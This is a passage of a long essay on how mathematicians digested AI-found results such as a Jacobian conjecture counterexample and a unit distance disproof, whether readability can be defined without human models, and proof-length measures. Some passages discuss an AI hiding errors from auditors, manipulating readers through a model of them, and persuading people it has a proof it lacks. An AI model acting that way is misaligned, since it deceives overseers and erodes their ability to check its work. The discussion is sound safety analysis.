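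What remains is to turn this into a map from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself. The pairs with resultant 1 form a four-dimensional space, but not the ordinary one. Tao therefore took a slice, by fixing one combination of the cubic's four coefficients. Up to a change of variables there are three kinds of slice, and only one kind works. Fixing the coefficient of $s^3$ at 1 fails, for example. It makes $ac = 1$, so $a$ is never zero, but on ordinary space a polynomial that is never zero has to be constant. Fixing the coefficient of $s^2t$ at 1 succeeds. The conditions are then

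$$a^2e - abd + b^2c = 1, \qquad ad + bc = 1$$

If $a$ is not zero, we can choose $b$ and $c$ freely and solve for $d$ and $e$. If $a = 0$, the equations become $b^2c = 1$ and $bc = 1$, which force $b = c = 1$ and leave $d$ and $e$ free. Every value of $a$ therefore gives a plane, and the planes fit together into ordinary space. To see this, set

$$a = x, \qquad b = 1 + xy, \qquad c = 1 - \tfrac32 xy - \tfrac12 x^2 z$$

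Solving for $d$ and $e$ requires dividing by $x$ and $x^2$, but the division leaves no remainder, so both are polynomials in $x$, $y$ and $z$. The original formulas now make sense. $F_1 = be$, $F_2 = 2(ae+bd)$ and $F_3 = 2ac$ are the three remaining coefficients of $LQ$, with the last two doubled.

The three points make sense as well. Their common image, (−1/4, 0, 0), stands for the cubic

$$s^2t - \tfrac14 t^3 = t\left(s - \tfrac12 t\right)\left(s + \tfrac12 t\right)$$

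and each point singles out one of its factors as $L$. The first point, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, gives $L = t$. The second gives $L = s - t/2$, and the third gives $L = -(s + t/2)$.

A reader who has followed this far can answer new questions, such as whether the map reaches every point, even though the answer isn't apparent from the three formulas alone. The map can't reach a point that stands for a perfect cube, because $L$ and $Q$ would then share a root and the resultant would be 0. For example, the cube $(s + t/3)^3$ has an $s^2t$ coefficient of 1 and corresponds to the point (1/27, 2/3, 2), so no choice of $x$, $y$ and $z$ gives that point.

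### Degrees of understanding

Tao could verify by calculation that the slice was ordinary space, but he wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) supplied one in August, without using AI, in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space*. For each possible root of $L$, the quadratics $Q$, counted up to scale, form a projective plane (a plane with a line added at infinity). Two lines have to be removed from this plane: the quadratics that share the root of $L$, and those whose product with $L$ has no $s^2t$ term. Van Dobben de Bruyn proved a general criterion for when the space left after such removals is ordinary. Here it requires the two lines to coincide for exactly one root of $L$, which they do at $L = t$, the case $a = 0$ that Tao had to treat separately. The criterion also determines which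 slices fail to be ordinary space, which many of the explanations online had left out.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain less. Multiplying $x$ by $\lambda$ and dividing $y$ by $\lambda$ and $z$ by $\lambda^2$ only rescales the map's three outputs. They derive exactly which terms appear, such as $x^2y$ and $x^3z$ in $F_3$, from this symmetry and two further conditions. They leave the coefficients as an open problem, though Tao's derivation produces them. One of the conditions, on the shape of the highest-degree terms, also looks as if it came from inspecting the answer.

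In September van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, tested whether a person could have found the map by hand. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985. His starting point was that no component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. $F_3$ is $x(2 - 3xy - x^2z)$, so anyone who knows this fact can see that the map has no inverse without looking at the three points. Van den Essen set the third component to $x + x^2y + x^3z$, assumed that the other two were linear in $z$, and made what seemed the simplest choice at every step. Near the end he had one unknown left, with

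$$9\lambda^2 + 12\lambda + 4 = 0$$

This gives $\lambda = -2/3$, and the resulting map is Alpöge's with the variables rescaled. However, a former student had pointed out to him that the third component of the AI's map factors. People can evidently rebuild the map with a good hint, but that is much easier than finding it without one.

Alpöge's map typically sends three points to one. Within a day, Andrew Gallagher had varied it to produce an infinite family of counterexamples, including maps that typically send four points to one, five to one, and so on. David Speyer then explained the family using the tangent lines of a plane curve. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended Speyer's idea from curves to surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues, which gave new counterexamples in every dimension above two.

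People came to understand the counterexample in stages. In July, Tao could explain and rebuild it, though one step rested on calculation, and van Dobben de Bruyn removed that step in August. None of this work explains how Claude Fable found the map.

### The unit distance problem

OpenAI's unit distance counterexample of May 2026 began as a full proof rather than a bare formula, so digesting it was a different kind of task. Erdős's best construction for many unit distances among $n$ points was a square grid, which uses sums of squares like those of Diophantus. Since 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², and the order and signs can vary, every grid point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Multiplying 65 by 17, a prime that is also a sum of two squares, raises the number to 32. Shrinking the grid then turns the chosen distance into 1.

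Longer distances need a larger grid, which offsets most of the gain. Erdős got $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no construction could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, but OpenAI's model found one that does.

In a second post, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), Tao put the two constructions into one formula. The points of the grid are Gaussian integers, which have degree 2 because it takes two whole numbers to specify each. Suppose we use a number system of degree $D$ and a distance built from $t$ primes, each of size about $T$. On an optimistic count there are about $n = T^{Dt/2}$ points, each with about $2^{Dt/2}$ others at the right distance, so the number of pairs is about

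$$n \cdot 2^{Dt/2} = n^{\,1 + \frac{\log 2}{\log T}}$$

Erdős kept $D$ fixed and used more and more primes. Small primes soon run out, so $T$ grows and the exponent falls to 1. The model kept the primes fixed and let $D$ grow, so the exponent stays constant. A construction found with Anthropic's Mythos model lets both grow and gives a result in between. Tao remarked that in another history this construction might have come before OpenAI's proof, as a natural step toward it from Erdős's grid.

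The optimistic count leaves out the fact that unique factorization usually fails in large number systems. If it fails too badly, the loss outweighs the gain. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, recognised that the model had handled this by combining known ideas. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build endless towers of number systems in which the failure stays limited. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers with infinitely many suitable primes. One of the nine mathematicians, Melanie Matchett Wood, complained that the model's paper did not properly credit this earlier work.

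Recognising these ideas also made the proof shorter. The model had used many primes and carefully balanced their number against the size of the number systems. Will Sawin noticed that high powers of a single prime are enough, and the digested proof uses 101 in its worked example. The group also replaced the model's towers with ones that are simpler to write down. The argument now takes a few pages for a reader with a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory.

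The digested version included the first explicit exponent, about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within weeks, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014. According to Tao, the record was 1.0358 by early July. The exponent cannot exceed 4/3.

Sawin also explained why experts had missed the idea. In any fixed number system, the natural generalization of the grid gives only Erdős's bound, so they had no reason to expect that using larger and larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample, but found the case of growing degree "very scary".

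Ideas from the proof soon helped with a different problem. According to the sum-product conjecture, a finite set $A$ of numbers must have either nearly $|A|^2$ different sums of pairs or nearly $|A|^2$ different products, where $|A|$ is the size of the set. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built large sets in which both counts stay well below $|A|^2$. They write that the unit distance counterexample inspired them to try number systems of large degree. The new construction needed far less number theory than that counterexample, and they report that its main ideas were almost entirely human. The conjecture may still hold for whole numbers.

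Machines can make this kind of contribution too. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), on another question in plane geometry, credits its decisive idea entirely to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. That idea also uses number systems of this kind.

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asked whether anyone had learned something new about the problem from the unit distance proof, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful in discrete geometry than people had suspected. But it introduced no new geometric tools, which he thinks a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have required.

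### Compression and feeling

A sceptic could accept all these facts and deny that understanding is anything special. On one such view, understanding a result is just storing it in fewer symbols. Timothy Gowers's notion of "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", from his contribution to Alon and colleagues, helps make this view precise, although he offers it as a measure of how hard a proof is to find. It is roughly the length of the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct the proof. For unit distances, the hints might include "look for a counterexample" and a suggestion to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the whole list would be fairly short.

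The two cases only partly fit this view. The unit distance proof shrank as people came to understand it, but Alpöge's map was already only three lines long, and Tao's explanation of it takes several pages. Sawin's paper is longer than the digested proof and about as long as OpenAI's original, yet it improves the gain over Erdős's exponent by a factor of more than 10³⁵.

The Jacobian map has a much shorter description, which a defender of compression could cite in reply. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) gives it in one sentence: the points are cubics with one simple root marked, and the map removes the mark. This description is useful only to someone who can turn it back into polynomials, choose the slice and see why the result is ordinary space. Gowers makes the same allowance with "modulo experts". A short list of hints is enough for experts because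 they already have the abilities, and those abilities, rather than the list's shortness, explain what they can do with it.

Gowers's own experience counts against another view, that understanding is the feeling that a thing makes sense. He thought the unit distance conjecture would probably be proved some day, because it would imply a related conjecture about distinct distances that Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved. This story made sense to him, but it was wrong, and because of it he never thought of looking for a counterexample. Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, so readers may get the feeling of understanding without the abilities.

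The feeling is still useful. Tao could derive every coefficient of the Jacobian map but was still dissatisfied with one step. Understanding is also more than a feeling. Van Dobben de Bruyn's criterion applies in any dimension and to many spaces unrelated to cubics, so people can now recognise ordinary space in cases where they previously had to calculate.

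## Can readability be defined without the human mind?

When Terence Tao kept algebraic geometry to a minimum in his account of the Jacobian counterexample, he was making a decision about readers. A restricted AI has no information with which to make such a decision, which suggests an argument that it cannot write for people at all:

1. Readability is a relation between an output and a reader.
2. To produce readable outputs reliably, a system must carry information about the reader.
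3. That information is a human model of the kind that restricted AI is meant to avoid.

If all three premises are true, developers must choose between reliably readable outputs and a system without human models. The word "reliably" is needed because any prover may occasionally produce a clear proof by chance.

### Concepts that belong to the subject

Muggleton and Michie (1996), in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, define an interaction with a machine as intelligible to a person if the concepts the machine uses in it remain logically equivalent to concepts the person has. Both sets of concepts can grow, so people can learn new ones. The definition still depends on the reader, so the same output may be intelligible to one person and not to another.

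In 2021, however, the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that most of the world can be summarised with relatively little information, and that people and many kinds of AI will arrive at roughly the same summaries. A box of gas, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure capture almost everything about them that matters from across the room. If the hypothesis is right, a system that studies only gases will end up with the concept of temperature, and a physicist will recognise it.

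In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem about when this has to happen. Suppose that two observers make the same predictions about two measurements, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. The first observer's variable $\Lambda$ can be worked out from either measurement alone, so

$$\Lambda = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$$

The second observer's variable $M$ accounts for everything the measurements have in common, so once $M$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Then $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are also independent once $M$ is known, yet they are always equal. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary. So $M$ determines $\Lambda$, and the second observer's account contains the first observer's concept. For example, each measurement could be a different 1,000 flips of the same bent coin. Either set of flips gives a good estimate of the coin's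 bias, so any full account of what the two sets have in common must contain the bias, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows for such approximations.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it. Similarly, $2^{67}-1$ has a fixed set of factors, but Cole needed three years of Sundays to find them.

The Platonic representation hypothesis is a similar claim about neural networks. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024 that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from text and another from images. To test this, they took captioned pictures and compared each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. They used the overlap to measure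 how alike the two representations were. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the best score was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot or a little.

Language models learn from human writing, so their agreement with other models may partly reflect how people describe the world. Evidence from narrower systems is therefore more useful. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that simple formulas applied to AlphaZero's internal activity could predict many concepts that chess players use, although AlphaZero had not trained on human games. In December 2025 Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues at MIT compared nearly 60 scientific models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models represented familiar kinds of matter in similar ways, but nearly all the models produced representations that carried little information when given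 structures very different from their training data.

Other recent results are less encouraging. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed in 2026 that some popular measures of similarity between networks rise because the networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, though the same items were still close neighbours across models. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. One of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the other from ordinary training. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network for a skull could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the ordinarily trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. So a network can produce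 equally good output without having sensible concepts inside, and in this experiment the sensible concepts came from a process that people had steered.

McGrath's method can also miss concepts, since it looks only for those that people have already named. A network could contain all of the named concepts and still compute its output mostly from others.

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is entirely right, a shared vocabulary doesn't determine how much a writer should explain. The difference of two squares is part of arithmetic regardless of who is reading, but a writer who uses it still has to decide whether to spell it out. So readability still depends on the reader as well as the text, though the subject matter may determine more of it than the argument suggests.

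### The human window

Donald Michie's work on chess endings in the 1970s and 1980s offered a way to describe the reader using very few facts. The players who failed to beat Ken Thompson's queen-against-rook table in Toronto wanted to know the ideas behind its defence. They could not learn these from Thompson or the program, because the table contained only positions and moves. Michie said the table had "no conceptual interface".

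Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, reconstruct the theory he developed from this. Programs that play an ending perfectly can trade calculation for memory. At one extreme, a program stores only the rules and searches through every line of play. At the other, it stores the right move for every position and calculates nothing. Between the extremes are programs that group positions together:

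| Program | Can a person see why its moves are right? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess and a full search | Yes | No |
| Types of position, each with a short-term goal and a small search | Yes | Yes |
| Types of position, each with a move | Depends on the types | Yes |
| Table of every position | No | Yes |

The human window is the range in which both answers are yes. Its edges depend on human memory and calculating speed. Muggleton and Michie list six rough figures for these, including seven items in short-term memory, 18 mental discriminations a second and two seconds to retrieve a chunk from long-term memory. With ten legal moves at every turn, looking six single moves ahead produces a million lines, which would take a person more than 15 hours to check at 18 lines a second. The table for queen against rook has about four million entries. Someone who had memorised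 it would need about three months without sleep to recall every entry once, at two seconds each.

Michie wanted programs inside the window so that people could supervise them. His example was a Dutch steel mill run by Hoogovens, where a computer controlled the speed of the rollers and operators could override it. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing. They were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when it went wrong.

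In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton described a similar standard for machine-learning models, which he called simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and, given an input, work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton pointed out that no type of model is always simulatable. For example, a decision tree with thousands of branches is harder to simulate than a tiny neural network.

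Both standards describe the reader only in terms of capacity. Anyone can work through the three formulas of Alpöge's Jacobian map with pen and paper, so the map is simulatable, yet for a short time nobody understood why it worked. The human window also requires that a person be able to see why the moves are right, and memory and speed alone don't determine whether someone can.

A program built from human knowledge can still be unreadable to an expert. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes how Ross Quinlan used a learning program to decide whether the side with the knight, in the chess ending of rook against knight, is about to lose. Quinlan drew on human knowledge to choose 49 features of a position, and from 715 examples the program built a decision tree with 84 tests in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times as fast as the best search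 program that Quinlan could write, which had taken him months. But it was "completely opaque" to a chess master who could usually answer the same question within half a minute. The combinations of features along its branches presumably matched no idea that the master had.

### Limits that designers write in

A program can have readable outputs without containing any information about people. For example, the two-colouring program prints an odd cycle as its certificate because its designers knew that a short argument about odd cycles would convince a reader, but the program itself doesn't contain that knowledge.

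Michie reports that a program learned something its designers did not know. In the 1970s researchers in Illinois gave a learning program 307 cases of soybean disease, each described by 35 properties of the plant and its surroundings. The resulting rules misclassified one of 376 new plants. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist and specialist in these diseases, had written rules that were right 83 percent of the time, and he improved them to 93 percent. He then adopted the program's rules as his own reference material. The program had no information about Jacobsen, but people had chosen the properties, so the rules were already in terms that a pathologist used.

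When a vocabulary is not enough, designers can add limits on size and structure. In a 1995 program that learned chess endings, Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton limited each concept's definition to about seven clauses. A clause is a single rule, such as "a position is won if some move leads to a won position". They based the limit on the psychologist George Miller's estimate of short-term memory. Michie recommended breaking large problems into a hierarchy of smaller ones. WILLARD, a storm-forecasting program built this way, had 30 modules with one rule each and could explain its reasoning on demand.

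*Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) tested whether limits of this kind predict what helps people. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources so participants could not rely on experience. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these into explanations with words and pictures. Of 58 people recruited online, half saw only the right answers to practice positions, and the other half also saw the explanations.

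Explanations helped people find wins in two moves. For wins in three moves, people did worse after reading the explanations than before. For immediate wins, the explanations made no clear difference, probably because applying the rule was no easier than looking at the board.

The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, so a limit of seven would have let it through. Ai and colleagues therefore propose a limit that varies with the population. They count the programs a learner would have to choose between. With $m$ templates for clauses, at most $j$ conditions in each and $p$ basic concepts, the number of programs with $n$ clauses is about

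$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

In the island game $m = 4$, $j = 2$ and $p = 2$, so the number is $2^{5n}$. Each clause adds five bits, and the harmful rule takes 35 bits. Judging by participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the online group could manage two clauses (10 bits) and a group of university students could manage four (20 bits).

These figures are tentative. The limits came from the same people whose results they were meant to explain, and the main comparison included only nine students, two of them without explanations. Earlier trials with undisguised noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Still, the experiment makes it doubtful that one number suits every reader.

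Someone has to find out whether the audience can manage two clauses or four, but the designers can do this and write the answer into the program. Producing readable outputs reliably therefore does take information about readers, as the argument claims, but the system need contain only the limits and vocabulary its designers derive from that information. Whether limits on size and structure reliably produce readable outputs, and not merely short ones, is a harder question.

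### Yu and Jia's axiom

Yu and Jia try to turn readability into a formal requirement, which they call the Human Understandability meta-axiom. It is a rule about how people store, summarise and recheck proofs, and it adds nothing to the axioms of mathematics. Let $P$ be a complete proof and $a$ a verifier. The axiom requires that every verifier can have a version of every proof, $\Phi_{c,d}(P)$, for which

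$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(a,\ \Phi_{c,d}(P)\big) = \text{true}, \qquad c \le \beta(a), \qquad d \le \delta(a)$$

Here $c$ is a limit on the resources needed to go through the version, and $d$ is a limit on how far its meaning departs from the original, as measured by a function $D$. Each verifier $a$ has a resource budget $\beta(a)$ and a tolerance for lost meaning $\delta(a)$.

The symbols are the same for all verifiers, and verifiers can be machines. Facts about people enter when $a$ is a person:

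| Part of the axiom | If $a$ is Lean's kernel | If $a$ is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Budget $\beta(a)$ | Memory and running time | Hours, attention and background knowledge |
| Cost | A computer can measure it | Depends on what the person finds hard |
| Tolerance $\delta(a)$ | As near zero as one likes | Varies with the person and the field |
| Lost meaning $D$ | Zero for the unchanged proof | No agreed measure |
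| Verify | The kernel accepts | The person is satisfied |

If the only verifier is a kernel with a large enough budget, the original proof satisfies the axiom unchanged, even if no person understands it. The axiom requires human understanding only if people are among the verifiers, and then someone has to fill in the right-hand column. Yu and Jia acknowledge that there is no standard measure of lost meaning and say the tolerance is for people to negotiate.

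The axiom also assumes that a suitable short version exists. Yu and Jia concede that some proofs may not have one, and that mathematics would then divide into a part people can understand and a part they cannot. In the implementation they sketch, software replaces the deeper parts of a long proof with cryptographic hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the hidden material. For the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a reader might get the last step, in which 7,825 completes a triple in either group, with hashes for the rest. The reader could use the hashes to check that nobody had altered the rest of the proof, but would not learn from them why 5,180 and 5,865 have to be in the same group.

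The definition is useful for showing which facts about people a designer would have to supply. It doesn't remove the need for them.

### How much information makes a human model

The last premise is that any such information is the kind of human model that developers wanted to avoid. In the broad sense, even a limit of four clauses is a tiny human model, since it represents something about how people think. But the premise depends on whether the limit brings the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant described, such as manipulation and designs that only look good.

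The amounts of information about people differ enormously. Muggleton and Michie give their six figures to within about 30 percent. Specifying a number between 1 and a trillion with that accuracy takes between five and six bits, so the six together take about 33 bits. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system of 2022 that preceded ChatGPT, learned from about 33,000 prompts for which people had ranked between four and nine answers. Even with four answers each, the rankings could carry about 150,000 bits. The reward model also started from a language model trained on human writing, which contains far more information about people than the rankings do. To persuade a particular person, a system would also need to know something about that person's beliefs.

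Designers also have to consider what each fact about human readers could help a system do, not only how many bits the fact contains. "The auditors read only the first ten pages" is a very short message, but it would be extremely useful to a system trying to hide an error. A limit on working memory would be much less useful for that purpose, though a system could still hide a mistake in an argument long enough for readers to lose track.

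If a system models its readers, its designers also have to consider whether anyone could tell how it uses that model. In a discussion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, Scott Garrabrant said his main concern was that overseers may never be able to tell a system that models people in order to help them from one that models people in order to manipulate them. Distinguishing thoughts about physics from thoughts about people seemed to him much more feasible. His concern applies to a network that has learned to predict when readers will be satisfied, but not to a fixed limit, which is a number in the program that an inspector can read.

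A demand for readability can quickly grow into a demand for a model of the user. In 1996, Muggleton and Michie complained that programs generally had no model of their users' aims and so could not make helpful suggestions. They wanted software to include models of its human users. This is reasonable for an assistant that has to work out what someone is trying to do, but a restricted AI has to do without such models.

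### Results and process

Garrabrant and Shah also discussed the difference between training a system with feedback on its results and with feedback on the process by which it reached them, which helps to separate these cases. Results can be largely independent of people, as when a kernel checks a proof. But nobody knows a correct, purely technical standard for good reasoning in general, so people have to judge the process, and the system picks up information about them from their judgements. Shah suggested that feedback on process might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up the figure. It would add almost nothing for a marketing system, because the task already exposes the system to so much information about people.

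A demand for readability falls between a demand about results and a demand about process. It requires more than a correct answer, because a correct answer can be unreadable, but it doesn't require the system to show how it found the answer. Tao's account of the Jacobian map, for example, is readable and contains nothing about how Claude Fable came up with the map. The argument that the system hands over must be readable, and this argument resembles a process because a reader follows it from one step to the next.

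What the system learns about people then depends on the source of the feedback on that argument. If mathematicians rate each proof for clarity and developers train the system on their ratings, the system also receives the information about the mathematicians that those ratings carry. Michie described a milder version, in which an expert looked at the machine's rules, asked whether they made sense and whether she could check them in her head, and supplied new examples where they fell short. Each round passes on a little about what she finds clear, and over thousands of rounds this would add up. If instead a program rejects any proof in which a lemma has more than four conditions or uses a term outside an agreed list, training can proceed as it does with a kernel. People wrote the rule, but they do not react to the outputs, so the system learns nothing about them beyond the rule.

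The argument therefore fails at its last premise, at least for readers whom designers can describe in advance with a vocabulary and a few limits. It does hold if the system must adapt its explanation to whoever is reading. A good teacher notices when a student is lost and tries another explanation, and a machine can do that only with some model of what the student has understood.

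## Brevity, modularity and description length as measures of readability

Besides setting fixed limits, such as four clauses per rule, designers could try to capture overall readability with a proxy measure that a program computes from the output alone. Training a restricted AI against such a measure works only if people understand the outputs that score well.

### Three measures

The simplest measure of readability is length. In *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, Krajíček and Pudlák distinguish the number of lines in a proof from the number of symbols. A proof can have few lines but very long formulas, so it can be shorter than another proof by line count and longer by symbol count.

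*Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (Kinyon, 2018) describes simplifying a computer-generated proof of a theorem in algebra. The first proof had 470 steps, and one formula had 87 symbols. Kinyon fed the steps back to the prover as hints for a new search, which gave a proof of 265 steps, and another round gave 236. He then made the prover discard any formula of more than 48 symbols, and it found a proof of 192 steps with no formula longer than 41 symbols. Tightening the limit further led to a proof of 195 steps with no formula longer than 34. Kinyon thought the choice between the last two proofs depends on context.

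A proof or program is modular if people can use its parts without knowing how they work inside. In mathematics the parts are mostly lemmas, and someone who cites a lemma needs its statement but not its proof. Modularity can be measured by counting, for each part, the symbols in its own proof plus those in the statements it cites, which is roughly how much a reader has to read to check that part. In a modular work, even the largest of these counts is small compared with the length of the whole work.

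Researchers use cruder counts, and they don't always agree on whether a higher count is better. *ImProver 2* (2026), which presents a system for rewriting Lean proofs, treats a proof as more modular the more separate intermediate goals it sets up, for example with Lean's `have` command. But *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) treats a large number of `have` steps as a warning sign, because other proofs can't reuse the facts established in those steps.

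Description length counts an output together with the vocabulary needed to write it. Let $D$ be the data, here a set of proofs, and let $H$ be a hypothesis about their common structure, here a library of lemmas. The description length is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the library and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the proofs when they can cite it. Suppose that ten proofs have 100 symbols each, that all ten contain the same 40-symbol argument, and that citing a lemma takes one symbol:

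| Library | $L(H)$ | $L(D \mid H)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The shared argument as a lemma | 40 | 610 | 650 |
| Each whole proof as a lemma | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

If we counted only the length of the proofs, the last library would score best, even though it only moves material from the proofs into the library. Counting the library's length as well prevents this.

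*Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) uses a similar calculation to choose lemmas for automated provers. If a part of size $s$ occurs $r$ times, writing it only once saves $(r-1)s$ symbols. In the example, this is 9 × 40 = 360 symbols, or 350 after subtracting one for each of the ten citations. A lemma that occurs only once saves nothing, even if it might help a reader.

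### What happens without lemmas

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove every cut from a proof in pure logic, a process called cut elimination. Roughly, it copies a lemma's proof into each place that uses the lemma. If there are 30 lemmas and each one after the first uses the one before it twice, the expanded proof of the last lemma contains 2²⁹ copies of the first lemma's proof, or more than 500 million.

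Lemmas about all numbers at once save far more. Suppose that 0 has some property $N$, and that if $x$ has it, so does $x+1$. Without lemmas, a proof that 65,536 has the property must go through 1, 2, 3 and so on. A better way is to define a new property:

$$N_1(x):\ \text{for every } y, \text{ if } N(y), \text{ then } N(y + 2^x)$$

$N_1(0)$ is true because $2^0 = 1$. If $N_1(x)$ is true, using it twice takes us from $y$ to $y + 2^x + 2^x = y + 2^{x+1}$, so $N_1(x+1)$ is true as well. $N_1$ therefore behaves just as $N$ does: 0 has it, and it passes from each number to the next. We can define $N_2$ from $N_1$ in the same way, then $N_3$, $N_4$ and $N_5$, with the same few lines of reasoning each time. Starting from $N_5(0)$, we get

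$$N_4(1),\quad N_3(2),\quad N_2(4),\quad N_1(16),\quad N(65{,}536)$$

One more level would take us to $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits.

*Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) presents a family of formulas whose proofs grow only linearly if they can use lemmas. Without lemmas, the proofs eventually outgrow every tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$. One formula has a proof of at most 253 steps with lemmas, but needs at least $10^{19{,}200}$ clauses in resolution, the method behind many automated provers. *Upper bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1984) shows that a tower is always enough if its height may depend on the size of the original proof.

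Lemmas can also be added to a proof automatically. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) describes an algorithm that compresses the terms in a lemma-free proof and then constructs lemmas that correspond to the compressed terms. This can shorten a proof exponentially. Brevity and modularity often go together because good lemmas shorten the whole proof and divide it into smaller pieces for the reader.

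### Shorter but harder to read

They don't always agree, and the shortest version can be the hardest to read. Both of these lines of Python test whether the year `y` is a leap year:

```
y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
not y & (y % 25 and 3 or 15)
```

The upper line follows the calendar rule as most people learn it and has 19 tokens (names, numbers and symbols), while the lower line has 12. The lower line works because a year divisible by 25 is a leap year exactly when it is also divisible by 16, since 16 × 25 = 400, and any other year is a leap year when divisible by 4. Programmers call this kind of shortening golfing.

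The same thing happens with proofs. In 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to work out which algebraic laws imply which others. Each law concerns a single operation, written ◇, that combines two elements into one. One implication runs from the first of these laws to the second:

$$x = x \diamond (y \diamond ((z \diamond x) \diamond y)), \qquad x = x \diamond (y \diamond (z \diamond (x \diamond z)))$$

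The automated prover Vampire found an unintelligible proof with 62 steps, and Tao challenged others to find a different one. In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) responded with Krympa, a tool that splits a proof into lemmas, runs two provers to search for new proofs of each lemma, and assembles the shortest combination it can find. Krympa reduced Vampire's proof to 20 steps.

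Kinyon had a 24-step proof of a stronger result, that the first law implies $x = x \diamond y$. Although the law looks complicated, it only means that the operation ignores its second input and returns the first. Once a reader knows that, the implication is obvious. The 20-step proof is shorter but does not derive this fact, so it explains much less.

Krympa's largest reduction, from 151 steps to 10, shows the benefits of brevity. The proof starts from the law $x = y \diamond ((z \diamond x) \diamond (y \diamond x))$ and passes through these two identities:

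$$(x \diamond y) \diamond (z \diamond y) = z \diamond (y \diamond y), \qquad y = x \diamond (x \diamond (y \diamond y))$$

A reader can derive the right-hand identity by hand. The starting law, with its variables renamed, gives $y = x \diamond ((x \diamond y) \diamond (x \diamond y))$, and the left-hand identity turns the large bracket into $x \diamond (y \diamond y)$. The result is $y = x \diamond (x \diamond (y \diamond y))$, which means that combining $y \diamond y$ with any $x$ on the left, twice, gives $y$. Few people would have found this among 151 steps. Kondylidou and colleagues describe the shorter proofs as more intelligible but did not test them on readers.

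### Systems that rewrite Lean proofs

Rewarding a prover only when its proofs pass the kernel does not encourage short proofs. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) mention a machine-written Lean proof of a Mathematical Olympiad problem that ran to 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as the informal version. They trained a language model to shorten such proofs. For each of 145,000 proofs, the model wrote four candidates and Lean's checker removed the invalid ones. They then trained the model on the shortest valid candidate if it was at least 20 percent shorter than the original, and repeated the process on the shortened proofs.

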